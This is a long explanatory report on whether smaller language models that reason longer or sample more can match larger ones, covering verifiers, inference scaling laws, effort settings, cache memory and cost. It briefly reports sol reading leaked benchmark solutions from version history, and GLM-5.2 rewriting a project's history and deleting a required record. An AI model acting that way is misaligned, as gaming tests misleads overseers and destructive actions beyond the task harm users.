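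| 7 billion | 76.8% | 91.0% |
| 72 billion | 83.8% | 91.8% |

With search, the 3-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter model answering once, but it lost when both used search. Search narrowed the gap between them from about 20 points to 4, and the 7-billion-parameter model came within a point of the largest. The gap probably narrowed partly because the test was easy. The 72-billion-parameter model already solved about three-quarters of the questions more than 80% of the time, so search could improve its score only slightly.

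On the harder AIME problems, training made far more difference than search. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.7% with the largest verifier. A model of the same size trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 63.3% with a single chain of thought.

The verifiers also made some obvious mistakes. In one example, Liu and colleagues asked for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model answered 660, which contains sixes, when guided by one verifier, and found the correct answer, 2220, when guided by another. Each answer got a score of 0.81 from the verifier that guided it. Verifiers trained on one model's solutions often did badly on another's, and search with some of them did worse than a simple majority vote.

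### Training a model for repeated attempts

The experiments described so far tested how best to use finished models. In 2026, Roberts and colleagues asked what model a developer should train if it will make many attempts at each problem. The standard recipe, known as Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. It is designed to produce the best model for a given amount of training compute, without accounting for the compute needed to use the model afterward.

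They extended the recipe with a term for repeated attempts. In one version of their law, the model's loss on a task (a measure of error, so lower is better) is

E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts, and the other values come from fitting the data. A fixed training budget means that a smaller model can read more text, which lowers the second fraction. A fixed inference budget means that it can make more attempts, which lowers the third. The best size is the point at which these gains no longer make up for the loss from having fewer parameters. A second version of the law predicts coverage and allows for some questions being much harder than others. It favoured even smaller models.

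Roberts and colleagues fitted the laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They trained 21 of these models themselves because existing collections had too few small models trained on very large amounts of text. When they fitted the laws without those 21 models and predicted their results, the average error was 2.8% for the first version of the laws and 8.4% for the second.

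The eight tasks were simple enough for models of this size. They included predicting the last word of a passage, answering school science questions and doing short reasoning exercises. At the largest training budget, the best small, heavily trained model beat the best standard model on all eight. The table shows the estimated coverage on four of them, with the number of attempts the inference budget allowed.

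| Task | Small model, much more text | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage | 49.9% (37 million parameters, 27 attempts) | 27.3% (455 million, 2 attempts) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million, 27 attempts) | 18.4% (901 million, 1 attempt) |
| Simple facts | 14.6% (84 million, 12 attempts) | 5.8% (901 million, 1 attempt) |
| Easy school science | 0.14% (149 million, 7 attempts) | 0.07% (611 million, 2 attempts) |

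The 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter. With the same training compute, the 455-million-parameter model was trained on about 9 billion, close to the standard 20 per parameter. This also fits Levi's result that repeated attempts work best once a model has had enough training.

Some of the scores are tiny because Roberts and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce the exact text of the correct answer, instead of having it write out answers. From that, they calculated the chance of producing that text at least once in k attempts. The calculation assumes a perfect checker that uses no compute. It also treats every attempt as equally short, so the law doesn't cover a model that uses its budget on one long chain of thought.

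Small models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, though it was sometimes smaller. On science exam questions, a fine-tuned model with 84 million parameters reached 66.8%, while a standard model with 347 million reached 57.6%. The optimal amount of extra text under the laws was somewhat lower after fine-tuning than before, which agrees with earlier evidence that heavily trained models are harder to fine-tune.

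The same numbers are less certain to hold for models people use, because Roberts and colleagues project their curves to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest they tested. But developers have already been training small models on more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. By the token counts Roberts and colleagues cite, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter and Gemma 2's 9-billion-parameter version on about 890.

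### Recognizing a correct answer

All of these language experiments used questions with known answers, which the researchers needed to grade the results and, in most cases, to train the verifier. The experiments are therefore good evidence about mathematics and other tasks with an easy, reliable check, but little evidence about tasks without one. Even on checkable tasks, the accuracy a user gets can fall far short of coverage.

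Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, measured this difference on tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, such as repairing software or setting up a server. They compared two 9-billion-parameter models with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models on such tasks. The better small model, Tmax-9B, solved 84.0% of the tasks in one set with 32 attempts at each, while GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% with a single attempt. On a harder set, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% and GLM-5.2 solved 62.3%. A task counted as solved for Tmax-9B if any of its 32 attempts passed the task's tests.

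They then had each model pick the best of 32 attempts by the other small model, Qwen3.5-9B, without seeing the test results.

| Who picks | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect checker | 85.0% | 56.2% |

Even when GLM-5.2 picked from the small model's 32 attempts, the result was worse than a single attempt by GLM-5.2 on both sets. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. However, the models judged only from a written record of each attempt, and Suvarna and colleagues suggest that a model might choose better if it could run its own tests on the finished work.

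*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined the scores of many weak verifiers, which narrowed the performance gap between models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and between the 70-billion-parameter models and the leading ones. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), smaller models with a verifier came close to larger ones on easier problems while using fewer FLOP, but the largest model kept its lead on hard problems.

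Mathematics has the same gap between coverage and usable accuracy. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) gave 441 hard geometry problems to a 7-billion-parameter model they trained for the purpose. The model solved 24.2% of the problems with a single attempt and 68.9% in at least one of 16 attempts. Choosing among the 16 answers by a vote weighted by a trained verifier gave only 38.0% accuracy. The verifier performed worst when the right answer appeared only once or twice among the 16, which is where repeated attempts should help a small model most.

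Many of the right answers also came from bad reasoning. For each of 195 problems that the model had solved at least once, Yue and Qu selected one solution with the correct final number and used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to check whether it followed from the facts given. GPT-5.4 accepted 12 solutions, rejected 181 and left 2 undecided. Human reviewers looked at 20 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them. Some of the solutions they didn't check may have been sound, but a test that checks only the final number would have marked all 195 as correct.

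## Reasoning models compared at different lengths of thought

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added extra thinking from outside the model, with search, a verifier or many separate attempts. Reasoning models do the extra thinking themselves, so comparing released models at different effort settings is closer to the choice users face. But developers seldom publish a model's size, training compute and token counts together, so these comparisons control for fewer variables.

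### Two sizes of the same model

The cleanest public comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for both at low, medium and high effort. Both went through the same later stages of training, which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes as fine-tuning on examples followed by a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers to practice problems. They differ mainly in size and training compute. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and training the smaller one took a little over a tenth of that.

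The table shows the models' scores without tools such as web search. The scores are percentages, except for the programming contests, which use ratings like those in chess.

| Test | 20b, low | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 80.0 |
| Programming contests (Codeforces) | 1366 | 2230 | 1595 | 2205 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 52.6 |
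| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 4.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Retail customer service (Tau-Bench) | 35.0 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 62.0 |
| General knowledge in 14 languages (MMMLU) | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 88.0 |
| Airline customer service (Tau-Bench) | 32.0 | 38.0 | 42.6 | 48.6 |
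| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 55.9 |

At high effort, the small model beat the large model at low effort on the first seven tests, and on the first four it also beat the large model at medium effort. It scored slightly below the large model at low effort on English general knowledge and well below it on the last two tests. When both models used high effort, the large one scored higher on all ten.

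Longer thinking helped the small model far more on AIME than on HealthBench. On AIME, going from low to high effort raised its score by 55 points, while the large model's advantage at low effort was only 13. On HealthBench, longer thinking added 2 points and the large model's advantage was 13. OpenAI attributes the models' strength in mathematics to their effective use of very long chains of thought, which averaged more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem for the small model. It says the small model does worse on knowledge-heavy tests such as GPQA because of its size.

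Tools narrowed one of these gaps. At high effort, the large model led on Humanity's Last Exam by 4.0 points without tools (14.9% to 10.9%) and by 1.7 points with them (19.0% to 17.3%). Web search may have made up for some of the small model's missing knowledge, but the models can also run Python code, and it isn't clear from the scores which tool helped.

The pair has a serious weakness as a test of whether longer thinking can replace size. The large model has 5.6 times as many total parameters as the small one (116.8 billion against 20.9 billion), but only 1.4 times as many active ones (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). This is because both models send each token through four experts per layer, although the large model has 128 to choose from and the small one has 32. By the simple rule for inference compute, the small model's 20,000 tokens on an AIME problem use as much computation as about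 14,000 tokens from the large model, so at equal compute both models would be thinking at length. The pair is therefore a better test of whether longer thinking can replace stored parameters than of whether it can save computation.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran both models on 19 medical tests with checkable answers and recorded the chip time. It ranked models by win rate, which is the share of the other models in the study that a model outscored on each test, averaged across the tests.

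| Model and effort | Win rate | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20b, low | 48.2% | 1.1 |
| 20b, medium | 52.0% | 2.8 |
| 20b, high | 53.6% | 22.2 |
| 120b, low | 55.2% | 2.6 |
| 120b, medium | 57.7% | 5.5 |
| 120b, high | 58.7% | 39.0 |

The small model at high effort used nearly nine times as much chip time as the large one at low effort and still ranked below it. Moving the small model from medium to high effort took eight times as much chip time and raised its win rate by 1.6 points, leaving it another 1.6 points short of the large model. If a further eightfold increase added the same gain, the small model would match the large one using about 70 times the large model's chip time. The true multiple is probably higher, because the step from low to medium effort had added more than twice as many points for less than three times the chip time. The chip times are approximate because Warner and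 colleagues did not tune the software for each model.

### Wider gaps in size

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in 2026, probably spans a wider range of sizes. It has three models, luna, terra and sol, from cheapest to most expensive. OpenAI has not published their parameter counts. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested all three at five effort settings. The same tests cost about $50 with luna and $1,500 with sol, although price is only a rough guide to size.

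| Test | luna, extra high | terra, low | sol, no reasoning | sol, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 96.7% | 89.7% | 55.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.0% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 91.0% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.8% | 65.2% | 66.3% | 76.4% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro, corrected) | 56.8% | 50.0% | 43.2% | 59.1% |

At its highest tested effort, luna beat terra at low effort on every test, and also beat sol with reasoning switched off. Against sol at low effort, it tied in mathematics and trailed slightly on the other tests. The last two tests had 89 and 44 tasks, and each model tried each task once, so luna fell short by five tasks and one task, respectively. Chance could easily explain either gap. A small amount of reasoning raised sol's mathematics score by 41 points, so much of luna's apparent success against a "quick" large model depends on whether "quick"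 means brief reasoning or none.

The correction to SWE-Bench Pro in the last row reversed the result. In the original version, luna at extra-high effort scored 84.1% and sol at low effort scored 61.4%, a lead of 23 points for the small model. But that version left the official solution in the software's version history, and sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, luna trailed by 2 points. They report lookup rates only for sol, but luna probably did much the same. A model that works longer has more time to find a leaked answer, so leaks can make longer thinking look like a better substitute for size than it is.

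An effort setting also controls only part of the computation when a model works as an agent. On one set of tasks that luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning switched off and 5.4 at low effort. Each call rereads the growing record of earlier steps, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as those at low effort. A model with reasoning switched off may therefore think by trial and error instead, which a comparison of reasoning tokens alone would miss.

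*Medmarks* compares some models whose known sizes differ widely, but they come from different model families. Qwen3 14B with thinking had a win rate of 53.7%, almost the same as Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Qwen3 has a fifth of the parameters and used 11 hours of chip time, compared with Llama's 20. Longer thinking may explain this saving, but Qwen3 is also newer, and a different company trained it on different data, so some of its success may have nothing to do with thinking.

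Within the Qwen family, however, the larger model did slightly better. Qwen3 Next, with 80 billion parameters, reached 56.9% without thinking, while the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 55.9% with thinking. Qwen3 Next also took only about two-thirds of the chip time. Both have about 3 billion active parameters, so each token took roughly the same computation.

### An exchange rate from many models

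In the analysis for MIRI described earlier, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla pooled results from many released models to estimate how much extra thinking replaces a given amount of training. The analysis also compares the two gpt-oss models with each other. The larger one scored higher on every test at any given number of tokens, and it would probably still do so on most tests after allowing for its slightly higher computation per token.

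Each model's gain from more tokens varied widely. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more on harder tests, which agrees with Snell and colleagues' finding that extra thinking did little for a small model on the hardest problems.

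Ruiloba Portilla describes the figure of 5.15 as a gain per additional token, but the calculation uses the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. Each model's slope comes from only two settings, low effort and high effort. A ratio of slopes can also be large because the smaller slope is close to zero. Gains of 1 and 5.15 points would give the same ratio as gains of 4 and 20.6 points.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thinking replaces training compute most effectively on harder, longer tasks. But the slopes suggest that thinking longer is least likely to help a small model catch up with a large one on those tasks, because the large model's lead grows as both think longer.

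In the pooled comparison, on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the performance of models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP that used 111,300. These totals are for a whole run of the test. If a run covers each of the 198 questions once, the models with less training compute wrote about 8,100 tokens per question and the others about 560. The ratio between the totals is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, but the analysis reports it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

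Converting tokens into computation also requires the sizes of the models. If the models with less training compute were the same size as the others but trained on less text, each token would take as much computation, and they would use 14 times as much in total. If both groups followed the standard training recipe, a tenth of the training compute would mean about a third of the parameters, and the ratio would fall to about 4.5. If the whole difference in training compute came from having a tenth of the parameters, the ratio would fall to 1.4. The same token counts could therefore mean that the models with less training compute use anywhere from 1.4 to 14 times as much computation when answering.

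Ruiloba Portilla says the result agrees with the rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson, whose full version distinguishes three kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or skills | About 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks with steps in sequence or separable parts | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
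| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

They had seen the last kind only in programming and formal mathematics. They also expected that a developer could make the opposite trade, cutting compute per answer at least tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute in training.

The token ratio of 14 falls within the first range, but the computation ratio might be as low as 1.4, so the agreement is loose. GPQA also depends on specialist knowledge, which the first row excludes. The rule dates from July 2023, before the first reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson based it on methods such as tree search in Hex, repeated sampling of computer programs, and pruning, which removes unimportant parameters from a trained model. They discussed chain of thought but had no estimate of how much training compute it could replace. They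 started from models such as GPT-4, which normally did little thinking before answering, whereas a model that already writes 20,000 tokens has used up some of the available range.

They also warned against multiplying the savings from different methods, because methods that work in the same way interfere with each other. For example, a developer who has trained a model to check its own work may gain less from adding an outside search. They expected combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude.

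Any single exchange rate is therefore very uncertain, which matters for laws that use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny.

### What else differs between the models

The pooled estimate also depends on how Ruiloba Portilla summarized the data, which was to group test runs by training compute and number of tokens, then average the ten highest scores in each group. Each point on a curve can therefore represent a different set of models, and the curve may not match the results of any single model.

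Taking the top ten also favors larger groups. Suppose that scores in two groups follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one group has 20 runs and the other has 100, the top ten will average about 8 points above the mean in the first group and about 18 points above it in the second. The second group would look 10 points better only because it was larger.

Each training-compute group spans about half an order of magnitude, so two models from groups nominally ten times apart could differ by anything from 3 to 30 times. Many of the values are also estimates, because most companies don't disclose training compute for their closed models.

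Comparisons between models released at different times probably overstate the benefit of longer thinking, because newer models tend both to write more tokens and to score higher at the same number of tokens. Among models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, those that think longest are likely to be recent, so they also benefit from better data and training methods. Comparing effort settings of one model avoids this problem, since nothing else about the model changes.

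Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the comparison. It can improve a small model more than extra thinking does. In Liu and colleagues' AIME results, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning far outscored an ordinary model of the same size that used search and a verifier. The distilled model does think for longer, but it learned to do so from a much larger model.

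A student model's ability depends on the compute used to train its teacher as well as on its own training compute. Suppose a teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and its student took 10²³. A database that counts only the student's own training will list it at 10²³. If the student matches a model listed at 10²⁴ by thinking longer, thinking will appear to have replaced nine-tenths of the training compute. A developer without access to such a teacher might be unable to build a small model that performs as well at any effort setting.

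Whether a small model learned from a larger one makes no difference to a user choosing between two finished models, but it matters for claims about how much training compute a capability requires. Similar effort settings can also come from different training methods. Sun and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 distilled specialist models trained with different length penalties, whereas Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model directly, with an effort value and a penalty for each token. The gpt-oss pair gives a cleaner comparison than most because both models had the same later training. However, if the fine-tuning examples came from a larger model, the small one may have benefited more from them.

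### When longer thinking stops helping

Scores don't always rise with reasoning effort, so the highest setting may not give a small model its best chance of matching a larger one. In OpenAI's tests, raising gpt-oss-20b's effort from medium to high lowered its score from 42.6% to 38.0% on airline customer service and from 12.9% to 10.8% on the hardest health conversations. On the airline test, its score at medium effort had equalled that of the larger gpt-oss-120b at low effort.

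In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found a similar peak at medium effort. They wrote 1,200 questions about short Wikipedia extracts, then made versions with invented names, dates and numbers in place of the real ones. The extracts contain the information needed to answer, except for some questions where the right response is that the answer isn't there. Stored knowledge should therefore matter less than on GPQA.

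| Model and effort | Real extracts | Invented versions |
|---|---|---|
| 20b, low | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| 20b, medium | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| 20b, high | 92.7% | 88.3% |
| 120b, low | 93.7% | 90.3% |

At medium effort, the small model scored within a point of the large one at low effort. At high effort, it scored below the large one on both versions. Its score dropped only 1.6 points from medium to high effort, but that is more than chance would readily explain. Someone who tested only the highest setting would have concluded that the small model could not quite match the large one.

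*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop on a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. HiToM, the hardest test in the paper, includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks a third believes, in stories where some characters deceive others. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort and 69.3% at its highest. On two simpler tests, effort made almost no difference.

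Limiting the length of thought helped smaller models on HiToM. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 55.8% without thinking and 48.1% with it, but 70.6% when Gong and colleagues stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. That was higher than the 32-billion-parameter version's score of 68.0% when thinking without that limit.

However, a likely alternative explanation is that some responses ran out of space before giving an answer. The researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens, or about 9,000 characters, wherever a model allowed it. The wrong answers of one model, DeepSeek-R1, clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of them may have been cut off. If so, stopping the 8-billion-parameter model at 1,500 tokens helped partly because it left room to answer, and o3's decline at high effort could have a similar cause. The experiment is good evidence that long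 reasoning does badly under a tight limit, but weaker evidence that it leads models to worse conclusions.

Averages also obscure some of the benefit of thinking. On the hardest HiToM questions, the 32-billion-parameter model's total of correct answers rose only from 97 to 107 with thinking, because the 49 questions it answered correctly only with thinking were mostly offset by 39 it answered correctly only without it. It answered another 58 correctly both ways.

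Long answers are often wrong, but this alone doesn't show that length causes mistakes. Warner and colleagues found that both gpt-oss models wrote more on medical questions they got wrong, yet raising the reasoning effort improved their scores on nearly every test. The simplest explanation is that models think longer about harder questions. Researchers have to vary the length of thinking on the same questions to find out whether the extra thinking does harm, as the effort comparisons do.

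Comparing effort levels with a single run per task can be misleading. When Sun and colleagues raised the model sol from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. In a separate experiment with four runs per task, they found that such reversals happened about as often as chance would predict, so most of the eight failures may have been due to chance.

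Some failures show how extra work can go wrong. In one task, the open model GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive information from a software project. At maximum effort it checked its work more than at lower effort, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep. The lower-effort run left the history alone and passed.

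## The cost in memory, waiting time and money

Raising a model's reasoning effort increases the arithmetic it does, the memory it uses, the time the user waits and the price. These don't all grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so two models that do the same amount of arithmetic can differ greatly in the other three.

### The key-value cache

When a transformer generates a token, its attention layers use information from all the earlier tokens. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which is used to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed on to them. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software keeps them in the chip's memory, in a key-value cache, instead of computing them again.

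The cache saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chip has to reread the whole cache for every new token. It reads about 100 entries per layer for the 100th token and about 20,000 for the 20,000th. Writing L tokens therefore takes about L²/2 reads per layer, so doubling the length of a chain of thought quadruples the number of reads.

In the earlier example, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote 20,000 tokens and one with 80 billion wrote 2,000. The small model needs about 200 million cache reads per layer and the large one about 2 million. If the small model has 32 layers, the large one has 80, and their cache entries are the same size, the small model reads 40 times as much data from its cache, even though both use the same inference compute by the simple rule.

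Memory traffic matters because chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers. Providers reduce the traffic per user for a model's parameters by serving many users at once, since the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for the whole batch. They can't share the caches this way because each user's text has its own.

### Small models with large caches

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, added memory traffic to the comparison between small and large models. For one attempt with a short prompt, their cost formula reduces to

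2PL + (r + I)DL²

where P is the number of active parameters, L the number of tokens written and D the size of the cache per token. The first term is the simple rule for inference compute. The second is the cost of attention, in which r reflects how many calculations use each stored number, and I is the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to fetch one. Multiplying by I converts memory traffic into "equivalent FLOP". The formula leaves out the fetching of parameters, on the assumption of large batches. For chains longer than 4,096 tokens, Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that attention costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as the arithmetic on parameters.

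Small models do poorly under this formula because their caches are large relative to their parameters. Cache size depends on the number of layers and the width of the keys and values, which shrink more slowly than the parameter count. For 32,000 tokens, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache, nearly three times the 1.2 gigabytes its parameters occupy. The 32-billion-parameter version needs 8 gigabytes of cache and about 64 for its parameters. It has more than 50 times as many parameters as the smaller version but reads only 2.3 times as much from its cache to write the same number of tokens. Doubling the parameters makes the cache only 1.18 times as large across the Qwen3 family, 1.27 times across Llama 3 and 1.46 times across Qwen2.5.

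Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that a 4-billion-parameter model can write about 24,000 tokens with the resources a 14-billion-parameter model needs to write 8,000, if resource use depends on parameters times tokens. If it depends instead on cache size times the square of the length, the small model can write only about 9,000 tokens, so it loses nearly all of its extra thinking time.

The study tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on two years of AIME problems and 50 programming problems, varying either the length of a single chain of thought or the number of attempts. It calculated costs for Nvidia's B200 chip. When the costs covered only arithmetic, as in most of the sampling experiments described earlier, every model size was the best choice over some range of budgets. When they also covered memory, moving to a larger model raised accuracy more than spending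 the same amount on longer reasoning or extra attempts, up to about 14 billion parameters. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gained from writing more than 10,000 tokens. Taking memory into account when choosing a model cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by up to two-thirds.

The threshold depends on the model family, and was about 7 billion parameters for Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The result is also less clear at low accuracy than the main text of *Kinetics* suggests. The main text reports that the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion one even below 40% accuracy, but an appendix describes the two as alternating in the lead until accuracy passes 40%. The results for repeated attempts measure coverage, so they assume a perfect checker that uses no resources.

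The comparison also depends on batch size. A model running on a home computer serves one user, so the chip fetches every parameter for each token and can't share that fetch among several users. Sadhukhan and colleagues accept that a smaller model may be the better choice in that case.

### Reading less of the cache

*Kinetics* also tests sparse attention as a remedy. For each new token, the model reads a limited number of cache entries, B, instead of all of them. The total work of attention then grows with B × L instead of L², so doubling the length only doubles the work.

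In the ideal version, the model reads only the entries most relevant to the new token. This raised the share of problems solved by up to 60 percentage points at small budgets and by more than 5 at large ones, and it made models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters the best choice over a wider range of budgets. These figures are an upper limit, because finding the most relevant entries normally requires examining all of them, and because the researchers picked the best settings for each problem using results they already had.

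A practical version groups the cache into blocks, averages the keys in each block and reads only the blocks whose averages best match the new token. This raised accuracy by up to 45 points at small budgets and matched the accuracy of full attention with less than an eighth of the resources. A server running the smallest model could handle an estimated 26 times as much work. Reading only the most recent entries is simpler, but it did much worse.

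*Kinetics* makes a case against small models that applies mainly to full attention. A provider with a good sparse attention method can recover much of the value of long reasoning, including in small models.

### Why more chips don't remove the wait

A model can't start on a token until it has written the one before. Extra chips let a provider serve more users or run more attempts in parallel, but they reduce the wait for a single chain of thought only by speeding up each token. To do that, the provider splits the model across several chips, which then have to exchange results in every layer.

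Suppose each chip reads 8 terabytes a second, parameters take two bytes each, and splitting the model adds two exchanges of 10 microseconds per layer. These figures are illustrative, and they ignore the cache. For one user at a time, the two models in the example would take roughly this long:

| Chips | 8 billion parameters, 20,000 tokens | 80 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
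| 8 | 18 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 64 | 13 seconds | 4 seconds |

Adding chips shortens the time spent reading parameters, but not the time spent on exchanges between them, so the small model always needs at least almost 13 seconds and the large one at least about 3. The small model takes about four times as long because it has four times as many sequential stages, 640,000 compared with 160,000. Spending more on hardware therefore favours the large model, which writes less.

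Speculative decoding partly overcomes this limit. A fast draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The speedup depends on how many predictions are right, and the main model still has to process the text in order.

Measured times for a released model closely follow the token count. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives results for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's Intelligence Index combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

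| Effort | Score | Tokens written in the whole test (millions) | Tokens per second | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 49 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 46 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 48 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 47 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 45 | 19.2 |

The model generated text at nearly the same speed at every effort level, so almost all the extra waiting came from longer outputs. Going from low to medium effort raised the score by 9 points and added three and a half minutes, while going from extra high to max raised it by only 2 points and added nearly ten minutes.

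### Answers under a deadline

When a model must answer by a deadline, setting it to reason at length can make it less accurate. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested this in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* on the two gpt-oss models, using GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They let a model finish a question at low or medium effort, then ran it on the same question at high effort, stopped it after the same number of tokens and took the answer it favoured at that point. Lower effort was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points.

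That design gives lower effort an advantage, because the cut comes exactly when the lower-effort run has finished. With a fixed cut at 512 tokens, lower effort led by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Most of that lead came from questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. On questions where both were still reasoning, neither had a clear lead. High effort could still be more accurate when it had time to finish.

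In 21% to 36% of the earlier answers, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 12% for unfinished high-effort reasoning. A model that has finished and is wrong tends to give its answer a very high probability, so its confidence does little to help the user spot the error.

When Carlon and colleagues stated a token limit in the prompt, Qwen3-14B typically reasoned for 12% to 17% fewer tokens, but the size of the limit barely mattered. Raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 increased the median length on GPQA only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. An instruction to be concise and reach a usable answer early worked better. On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%, though the gain at 2,048 tokens was too small to be sure of.

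These deadlines were in tokens, and each comparison was between settings of one model. When the deadline is in seconds, each model's writing speed also matters. At the speeds assumed in the first section (150 tokens a second for the small model and 50 for the large one), the large model finishes its 2,000 tokens in 40 seconds. By then, the small model has written only 6,000 of its 20,000 tokens. If the user needs the answer at that moment, the small model's score at full length is irrelevant.

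### Paying for effort

Customers who pay by the token have to choose an effort setting before they know how much effort the task needs. Sun and colleagues therefore call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for something whose buyers can't easily tell how much of it they need, even after seeing the result. When a run succeeds, the customer still doesn't know whether a lower setting would have worked too.

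Their October 2026 study, which compared effort settings in eight models, found that models often failed tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, every model solved at least one task at its lowest setting that it failed at its highest. On GPQA, the Inkling model solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low effort, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort. As noted earlier, these reversals happened about as often as chance would predict, so they are poor evidence that extra thinking harms a model. Still, a customer who pays for one high-effort run may not get a solution that a cheaper run would have produced.

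The evidence on cost is firmer. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so extra effort could not improve the result. They found that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most increases were smaller. On software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 sol averaged $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at extra high. Longer reasoning explained only part of the difference, because the number of model calls per task also rose, from about 15 to 28.

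Waiting can cost more than the tokens. The researchers valued a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, which raised the cost of those extra-high runs from $1.24 to $4.62. Across their comparisons on agent tasks, waiting made up between 58% and 98% of the total cost. This estimate assumes the user sits idle while the model works, so it overstates the cost for anyone who can do something else. But it counts only the time spent generating text, not the time spent in queues or running tools.

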